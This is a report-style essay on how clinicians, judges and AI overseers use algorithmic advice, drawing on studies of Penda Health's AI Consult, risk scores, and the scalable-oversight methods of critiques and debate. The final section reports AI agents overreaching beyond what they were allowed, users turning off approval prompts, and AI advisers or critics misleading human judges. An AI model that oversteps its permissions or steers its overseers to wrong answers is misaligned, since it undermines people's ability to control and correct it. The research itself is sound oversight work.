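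That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model dates from 2023 and physicians have since had more practice with these tools. The task also seems to matter. In a second trial, published in 2025, Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 did improve physicians' performance on patient care tasks.

Tests like these use written cases, so a physician has all the relevant facts in front of her and no patient waiting. In a clinic, she may not think to ask the AI, or its advice may come after she has already told the patient what to do.

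### An AI that checks every visit

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda gave the officers AI Consult, a tool that used a language model to review their notes when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions.

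Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe a second version in which GPT-4o automatically reviews each part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, when the clinician finishes it. The review runs in the background. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A serious concern triggers a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision as it is.

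From January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave this version to about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues could compare how often each group's visits ended "in red", meaning that the AI's last review of some part of the record still found a serious problem.

At first, the alerts made almost no difference. Both groups left 35 to 40% of visits in red, even though Penda's reviewers considered the alerts generally good. Penda then made the software faster and had clinicians who used it well coach their colleagues. Clinical leaders discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and Penda told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they compared with their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about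 40% among those who did not.

Independent physicians then looked for errors in a random sample of the records, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with AI Consult made each kind of error.

| Kind of error | First month | After active support began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
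| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the later period, clinicians with AI Consult made diagnostic errors in about 6 fewer visits per 100 and treatment errors in about 7 fewer.

The study gives better evidence for the tool than for the coaching. Penda randomly assigned access to AI Consult, but everyone with access received the coaching. During the same period, the software was getting faster and clinicians were getting used to it. The first-month figures are also imprecise, so part of the apparent improvement in diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance.

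Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. In the group that saw them, the share of visits in which the AI's first review of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it did not fall in the other group. Schultze and colleagues found similar learning in the laboratory.

The physicians judged only the written record, so finding fewer errors does not necessarily mean that care improved. A clinician who writes fuller notes in response to an alert may look more competent without treating the patient differently. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

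Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) tested the effect on patients more rigorously. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients for two weeks. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

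The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's.

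The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

As in the earlier study, clinicians with AI Consult produced better records. A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated their notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher. But the trial detected no improvement in how they prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure. The trial began only four days after the earlier rollout ended, in many of the same clinics. If some clinicians in the control group had already learned from the alerts, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

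An average over thousands of mostly minor illnesses can also hide a large benefit to a few people. Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed (Michigan Public, 2026). Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

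Neither Penda study measured how well GPT-4o would have done alone, so the studies cannot show whether a better interface closes the gap that Goh and colleagues found between a physician with a model and the model alone.

### Why clinicians leave alerts unresolved

#### Justified disagreement

A clinician may ignore an alert because it is wrong. In the trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

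The panel judged the clinician's response justified in 28.4% of all cases. Even if it had judged every response that fully followed an alert to be unjustified, it would still have found at least 65% of the decisions to depart from the advice unjustified.

However, the panel had not examined the patients, and a clinician may know that a patient cannot afford a test or has already tried a drug. The earlier study also suggests that a red alert is far from proof of an error. When the AI's final review of a diagnosis was red, physicians found a significant error in 46% of cases, compared with 21% when it was green. The alert was worth a second look, but more than half of the diagnoses were acceptable. For treatment, physicians found a significant error in 68% of cases with a red final review, so clinicians had less reason to ignore those alerts.

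#### Alert overload

Clinicians may stop reading alerts if they get too many. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on clinical software in which a high volume of recommendations substantially reduced acceptance. They also describe a study of three radiology departments, two of which stopped using the AI's input because reconciling it with their own judgment took too much mental effort.

Penda ran into this problem while testing AI Consult. The first version of the alerts flagged so many missing details in patients' histories that clinicians would have had to change their whole way of taking notes. Acknowledging one red alert could also trigger a review of an unfinished section, which produced another red alert. Penda fixed this fault and reserved red for the most serious problems. A lower threshold would in theory have caught more errors, but clinicians might then have missed the important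 alerts among the trivial ones.

#### Time

Penda first considered running the AI check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, which was too late for advice to be of much use. Penda moved the checks earlier, cut the average response time to under three seconds and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

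Reading the advice also takes time, although not much in these studies. The AI's predictions slowed the radiologists by about 4%, and the median visit in the Penda trial lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult. Even advice that is usually right may not help enough in an easy case to justify the attention it takes.

#### Liability

A clinician may also worry about who will take the blame. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a doctor who can either quickly confirm an AI's diagnosis or make her own. Her own diagnosis takes more effort but is more accurate. She uses the AI as long as her share of the loss from an error is no more than

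extra effort of her own diagnosis / (loss from an error × difference in accuracy)

In Xiao's main example, the extra effort is worth 60, the penalty for an error is 2,000, and the doctor is right 95% of the time when working alone and 90% with the AI. The limit is 60 / (2,000 × 0.05), or 0.6. If the penalty rises to 4,000, the limit falls to 0.3, so the same doctor is more likely to work without the AI when the stakes are higher.

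Xiao chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and the model is not evidence of what doctors do. The result also depends on assuming that the AI makes the doctor less accurate. If it made her more accurate, bearing more of the loss would give her a stronger reason to use it.

A radiologist who fears being sued for a missed tumour might raise her estimate of the chance of an abnormality when the AI flags one, but refuse to lower it when the AI finds none. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely, so this does not explain their errors. However, the radiologists were reading old cases and could not have been sued over them.

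Legal risk also depends on what other clinicians normally do. Korom told TIME that the results had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda". He was describing the company's expectations, not a legal rule, but if courts came to share them, a clinician who overrode a red alert might have to explain why, even if her reason was good.

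## Judges who receive a risk score

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble if released, whereas a clinician who ignores an alert may find out later that the patient got worse. But if the judge releases the defendant and he commits a crime, she may read about it in the newspaper. This gives judges a reason to be cautious, and the missing outcomes for jailed defendants make it hard for researchers to tell whether judges use risk scores well.

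### How a score becomes a recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. She can release him on his promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require bail (money he forfeits if he breaks the rules) or detain him. A pretrial risk score predicts whether he would miss a court date or get arrested again if she released him, not whether he is guilty. A sentencing risk score predicts whether someone already convicted will offend again.

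Many of these scores come from simple rule-based systems that add up points. Kentucky has used one since 1976. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the version in force from March 2011 to July 2013 assigned points for answers to questions about the defendant, with more for more serious factors. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk.

To turn a score into a recommendation, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If a state recommends release for everyone below 14 points, a man with 12 points qualifies. If it lowers the cutoff to 10, he doesn't, even though his predicted risk is the same. A judge who overrides the recommendation may think his score is wrong, or she may accept the score but disagree with the state's cutoff.

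### Kentucky judges return to their earlier practice

Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges could see a defendant's risk score but received no recommendation. A new law then required them to consider the score and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied what happened next. In the first months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points (The Intercept, 2020), with a larger rise among those rated low or moderate risk. By early 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

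Some of the defendants counted in the early increase would have paid bail and gone home anyway, so the law kept fewer than 13 in 100 defendants out of jail. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that risk scores had little effect on incarceration and that judges varied widely in how they used them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that Kentucky's tool also increased racial disparities in pretrial release.

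The drift back could be a response to experience. A judge who follows the recommendations will see some of the people she released commit crimes, because no tool is perfect. She won't see which of the detained defendants would have behaved well, whereas the forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments could see all of a model's errors. Her experience can therefore make the tool look too lenient even if it is accurate. But nobody has shown that this is why Kentucky's judges drifted back, and they may have paid less attention to the law once it was no longer new.

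### A recommendation as protection from blame

Kentucky used the same scoring system before and after June 2011, so the change that month also shows the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction. To study this effect, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses the fact that only defendants below a cut-off received a lenient recommendation.

Suppose that before the law, judges gave lenient bail to 40% of defendants with a risk score of 13 and 38% of those with a score of 14, and that afterwards the rates were 55% and 40%. Defendants with a score of 14 received no recommendation, and their rate rose by two percentage points. Without a recommendation, the rate for those with a score of 13 would probably also have risen by two percentage points, to 42%. The recommendation raised it by the other 13 percentage points, an increase of about 31% over 42%.

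Albright estimates that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. In a March 2024 version of the paper, Albright had estimated a 50% increase, so the size depends on the analysis, but the effect is large in both.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a defendant commits a violent crime after release, the judge can say she followed the state's recommendation. In a hypothetical case, a judge puts the harm of jailing a defendant at 20 and the blame she would face if he committed a crime after release at 100. She will release him only if the chance of a crime is below 20%. If the recommendation cuts that blame to 60, she will accept a risk of up to 33%, even though her estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

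This protection from blame would also explain why, in Harvey and Fischer's experiment, people took more advice on the most important judgments. But Albright did not measure blame directly, and a recommendation can also affect judges by showing them what the legislature wants and by giving a busy judge an easy default. A later summary of the paper makes the more cautious claim that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

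Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. A recommendation can therefore increase leniency on average and still widen the gap between two groups.

Fear of blame should also lead judges to follow recommendations to detain, because a judge who releases a defendant against such a recommendation is more exposed to blame if the defendant offends. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges in competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The defendants hadn't become more dangerous for those few weeks, so the judges were probably protecting themselves. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so it is not clear that the public was any safer.

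### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2002. Stevenson and Doleac studied tens of thousands of felony convictions from 2000 to 2004. In a 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, they reported that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, as judges in Kentucky had.

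The result was disappointing partly because judges often gave young defendants more lenient sentences than their scores suggested. Youth raises the score because young people are more likely to reoffend. But many judges also see it as a reason for a shorter sentence, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame for a crime than a 45-year-old. If a judge sends the older man to prison and the younger one home, and the younger one reoffends, a study that counts only new crimes will record a mistake, even though the judge may have known the risk and thought prison was the wrong punishment for someone that young.

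The score still made sentences harsher for young defendants. After Virginia adopted it, defendants under 23 were 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences became 12% longer relative to those of older defendants, according to The Washington Informer. The newspaper also reported longer sentences for Black defendants, but the evidence for this is more limited. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities statewide, but Black defendants fared worse relative to white defendants in the courts that relied on the score most.

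The published 2024 version of the study estimates what would have happened if judges had always followed the sentencing recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but young people would have received longer sentences. Whether the judges' departures from the recommendations did more good than harm therefore depends on how much lighter sentences for young offenders matter compared with keeping other people out of prison.

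That defence works only if judges know what they are departing from. *Breaking open the "black box"* (Prison Policy Initiative, 2018) cites a survey of Virginia judges in which only 29% said they were "very familiar" with the tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who doesn't know that youth raises the score may read a 19-year-old's high score as a sign of a serious criminal record. She may then give him a longer sentence because of his age, even though she believes his age should count in his favour. Like the radiologists who counted the same shadow twice, she would misuse the advice because she didn't know what it was based on.

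### A randomised trial in Dane County

Comparing sentences before and after a reform can confuse the effect of a score with the effects of other changes. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score based on the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and gave it to the judge in a random half of cases.

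In the first 1,891 cases, receiving the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. Tentative evidence suggests that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky. It had little effect on racial differences.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the trial to test whether the score made judges' decisions more accurate. They considered a decision correct if the judge required cash bail from someone who would otherwise have broken the rules, or released someone without cash bail who then followed them. Nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post cash bail would have done without it. Randomisation gets around this problem because the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would break the rules if released without cash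 bail.

For example, suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges require cash bail from 200 of them, and 130 of those released without it break the rules. With the score, judges require cash bail from 215, and 120 of the others break the rules. Since the groups are alike, the judges with the score must have required cash bail from ten more people who would have broken the rules. The other five additional bail orders went to people who would have followed the rules. The researchers can calculate these differences without knowing how any particular defendant would have behaved.

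The score did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Always following its recommendations would generally have been less accurate than letting the judge decide, with or without the score. The score may still have ranked defendants well, but the threshold for a harsher recommendation may have been set at the wrong level. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations might be too severe unless society considers new crimes very harmful.

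### Judges who override the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so a judge would not look worse just because she was more lenient. Their study, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

Judges in this city received a score from 1 to 6 for the risk that the defendant would miss court and another for the risk of a new arrest. The system recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants. It recommended release for everyone else, usually with check-ins by phone or in person. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. They still gave the advice some weight, as their release rate fell by 14 percentage points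 at the cut-off where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

#### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or get arrested, a misconduct rate of 15%. An algorithm would also release 80, but it would detain ten of those she released and release ten she detained. Three of the ten she released and it would detain committed misconduct, leaving nine cases among the other 70. The ten it would release instead are in jail, so we don't know how they would have behaved. The algorithm's misconduct rate could be anywhere from 9/80, or 11%, if all ten would have behaved well, to 19/80, or 24%, if none would have.

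The data alone can't show whether the judge or the algorithm did better. Angelova and colleagues assumed first that no detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released, and then that all of them would have. Under these assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

They narrowed this range by using the judges' rotating shifts, which assigned defendants to judges largely by chance. Lenient judges release some defendants whom other judges would have jailed, so the researchers could see how such defendants behave after release. For example, if judges who release 80% of defendants see misconduct among 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it among 13%, extending the trend suggests a rate of 14% if judges released everyone. The researchers repeated this calculation for defendants at or below each risk score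 to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates.

The estimates assume that the line continues in the same way. This is more plausible because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

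#### What the overrides achieved

In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the city could have prevented about 300 offences or missed court dates a year by following the algorithm, without jailing more people.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be as low as about 40%.

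The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so luck alone did not explain the difference. Overriding the algorithm less often did not explain it either. Experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not reliably predict who would do well, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

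Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with the rest. Both groups treated the facts used by the algorithm in much the same way. Their results seem to differ because of how they used other information, such as a defendant's address or mental health. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct especially well. They were also more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

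In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. As with the shop managers, information the algorithm lacks helps only if it is relevant to the decision.

Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set for release, rather than from better predictions. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to set conditions related to drugs or alcohol, which may have helped defendants stay out of trouble. The study treats each decision as a choice between release and detention, so it does not separate the effect of these conditions from the effect of better predictions.

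### Different aims or inconsistent decisions

A judge might defend her overrides by saying that she has aims the algorithm doesn't account for. She may release a mother who is slightly more likely to miss court, because jailing her would leave her children without a carer, and detain someone with a lower risk and no dependants. Her decisions would look like bad predictions to a researcher comparing them with the algorithm's, but the researcher's measure may be incomplete, just as the scores of INSPIRE's users might have left out things they cared about.

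Some versions of this defence do not fit the data. The study compares each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, so wanting to keep more people out of jail doesn't count against her. Angelova and colleagues also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges cared more about violent crime than missed court dates, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Racial fairness doesn't seem to explain the results either, because the judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller racial disparities among defendants with the same risk.

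The researchers also found similar results when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, and at more and less serious charges. These checks do not cover family responsibilities or the chance that a defendant would lose his job in jail. The same judges did poorly in both halves of their cases, which rules out bad luck, but a judge who always made allowances for parents would also have a consistently higher misconduct rate.

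The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. By that standard, overrides that increase misconduct at the same release rate are mistakes, even if a judge made them deliberately for humane reasons, though they may not be mistakes by her own standard. At sentencing, the law lets judges pursue several aims, so Virginia's judges could depart from the recommendations to spare young people without violating their legal duty.

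However, a judge can't defend every override by appealing to her values. If she thinks jail does too much harm to a defendant who poses little risk, that view shouldn't change from one day to the next. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendants. Yet the judges' release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower over the following four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth.

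The weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not change detectably. Based on the standard errors, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p is about 0.06), but the drop among the weaker judges is less likely to be. That drop was concentrated among non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 percentage points. A commitment to public safety would not explain why judges became stricter for a few shifts and then relaxed again, or why they did so mainly with non-white defendants.

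This evidence shows that some of the judges' decisions were inconsistent, but not how many of the harmful overrides came from inconsistency rather than other aims. A court could investigate this by giving judges the same written file twice, several months apart. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the exercise would resemble their normal work. If a judge released a mother of two in March and detained her on the same facts in September, the judge's concern for the children would not explain the difference. If the judge released her both times and could say why, the court would still have to decide whether the law should allow that reason.

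## People who use AI help to oversee other AI systems

Some people now have to judge an AI's work, whereas a bail judge who sees a risk score is still judging the defendant. For example, a moderator checks a chatbot's answers before customers see them, or a programmer decides whether an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, may delete a folder. The overseer can approve the output, reject it or investigate. When there is too much to read, a second AI may help by flagging likely problems, and the overseer then has to decide how far to trust both systems.

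### What a reviewer gains from flags

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful. An AI assistant reviewing them flags 80% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones, which gives 16 correct flags and 49 false ones. About three of every four flags are wrong, even though the assistant correctly passes 95% of the harmless outputs.

A reviewer who acts on a random 60% of the flags stops, on average, 9.6 harmful outputs and 29.4 harmless ones. If her employer persuades her to accept every flag, she stops all 16 harmful outputs but also all 49 harmless ones. Accepting every flag is better than ignoring them all only if letting a harmful output through is more than about three times as bad as blocking a harmless one (49/16). That is clearly true of instructions for making a weapon, but perhaps not of a slightly rude email.

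She can do better by investigating. Suppose she investigates every flag, then accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the false ones.

| What the reviewer does | Flags accepted | Harmful outputs stopped | Harmless outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 60% of flags at random | 60% | 9.6 | 29.4 |
| Accepts every flag | 100% | 16 | 49 |
| Investigates every flag | 37% | 14.4 | 9.8 |

The reviewer who investigates accepts far fewer flags than the one who picks at random, but she stops 50% more harmful outputs and only a third as many harmless ones. A manager who judged her by how often she followed the assistant would wrongly conclude that she had become worse at her job.

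None of these reviewers catches the four harmful outputs that the assistant missed, which are among the 935 it did not flag. A reviewer who assumes that unflagged outputs are safe may miss harmful ones that she would have noticed without help.

False flags also affect how she treats later ones. If she dismisses every flag unread, she is right three times out of four. If only two outputs in 1,000 were harmful, the same assistant would raise about 50 false flags and fewer than two correct ones, and she would be right to dismiss a flag 97% of the time. Clinicians who receive too many alerts stop reading them for much the same reason. She also finds out that a false flag wasted her time whenever she investigates one, but may never hear about the harm from a correct flag she dismissed.

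### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task and ask for permission before some of them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the person who approves these steps has to assess each one as an expert would, follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee side effects, while trying to do her own work.

People often approve actions by AI agents that they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw permission prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Those in the standard condition approved 40% of these actions (96 of 238). Those who had written their own permission rules in advance approved 67%, but they were prompted only about actions their rules had left open, so the comparison does not show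 that writing rules made people careless.

Outside the laboratory, some people turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an AI agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even a careful reader could not have made an informed choice.

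*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this habit of approving without looking "approval fatigue". It also describes measurements by the AI company Anthropic, which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Some may therefore have replaced step-by-step approval with general supervision. This lets them stop a mistake they can see developing, but interrupting is too late once the agent has deleted a folder.

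A better interface does not necessarily make people more accurate at checking an AI agent's work. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants using the usual log of steps and summaries missed small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. Asking reviewers whether they like an interface may therefore not show whether it makes them more accurate.

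### Critiques, verdicts and evidence

An assistant can also explain what it thinks is wrong. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025). Later work extended the method to computer code. But AI critics can invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes. A reviewer who finds more flaws may also reject more good work.

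Critiques are useful if people can judge an argument about an answer more easily than they can work out the answer. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) offers some evidence that they can. On maths questions from China's university entrance exam, people who answered the questions themselves did worse than a small AI model. When they judged answers by critiquing them, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the model's original answers.

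In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help for people judging whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini was accurate. These raters were recruited online and could search the web, and the researchers compared their answers with labels from high-quality human raters. A second AI also searched for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence.

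The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority vote of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be slightly smaller.

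They then gave raters ten forms of assistance. Search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's opinion, worked best on the difficult sentences and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When the assistant also showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, raters relied on it too much. This was a particular problem because the AI was less accurate than the raters on the sentences they received.

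As raters improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them toward an answer became harmful. An organisation that tests an assistant on new reviewers may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

Overseers must also act on the errors they notice, and many experts in *EduPanel* (2026) apparently did not. They checked the verdicts of an AI that rates teaching videos, and the researchers had planted errors in some of those verdicts. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct verdicts. But they changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases when the AI was wrong, barely more than the 17% when it was right.

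### Listening to two AIs argue

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to oversee AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who is right. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In early experiments, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text, but debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not.

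Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half the participants held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. The AIs cited sources, and participants could question them.

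In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. The experiment included 507 human judges across several versions. Those in the debate version read a short written debate and could not question the debaters. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

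| Subject and kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues also found that when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge ended up wrong 51% of the time. Chatbots persuaded investors to choose a worse fund in much the same way. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up less often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser (12 to 20% compared with 27 to 41%, depending on how confident they had been).

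The newer experiment's results are less impressive than the 16-point rise suggests. The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points. The judges clearly improved on their mistaken first answers, but they may have ended up no more accurate than chance. Their final accuracy was also not reliably higher than that of judges who heard a single adviser.

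Carro and colleagues found that combining several judges' votes after the debate worked better, with majority votes right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Discussing the debate in a group brought no further improvement. In a larger pool of judges who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An organisation could accept the confident judgments and check the others further, though about a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

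Both experiments compared debate with an adviser that was right only half the time, so anyone who trusted it completely would do no better than chance. A real AI is usually right more often, so a harder test is whether the reviewer does better than she would by just accepting the AI's answers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran this test with 192 people and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each participant answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on three of the four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, below the model's own 75%.

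The model was wrong on one question for each participant, and only 72 of the 192 participants answered that question correctly. In 40 of these 72 conversations, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the chat. Warning people that an AI makes mistakes and suggesting how to cross-examine it was not enough to protect most of them.

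Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They relied on the model less and did better when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not reliably higher (73% compared with 69%). In a second study, participants became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Looking answers up may not give reviewers an independent check if they search mainly for confirmation.

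### Beating the better of the two

Recchia and colleagues' participants did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which is a common result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

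The same researchers' update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, if the better of those two averaged 80, people with AI would average 76.5.

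The comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, uses only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The benchmark is also slightly too demanding, because if a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the analysis compares the combination with that one.

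Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This division of work did not vary at random across studies, so it may not have caused the better results. It does fit the Google DeepMind result, where people and AI each judged the sentences they were better at judging.

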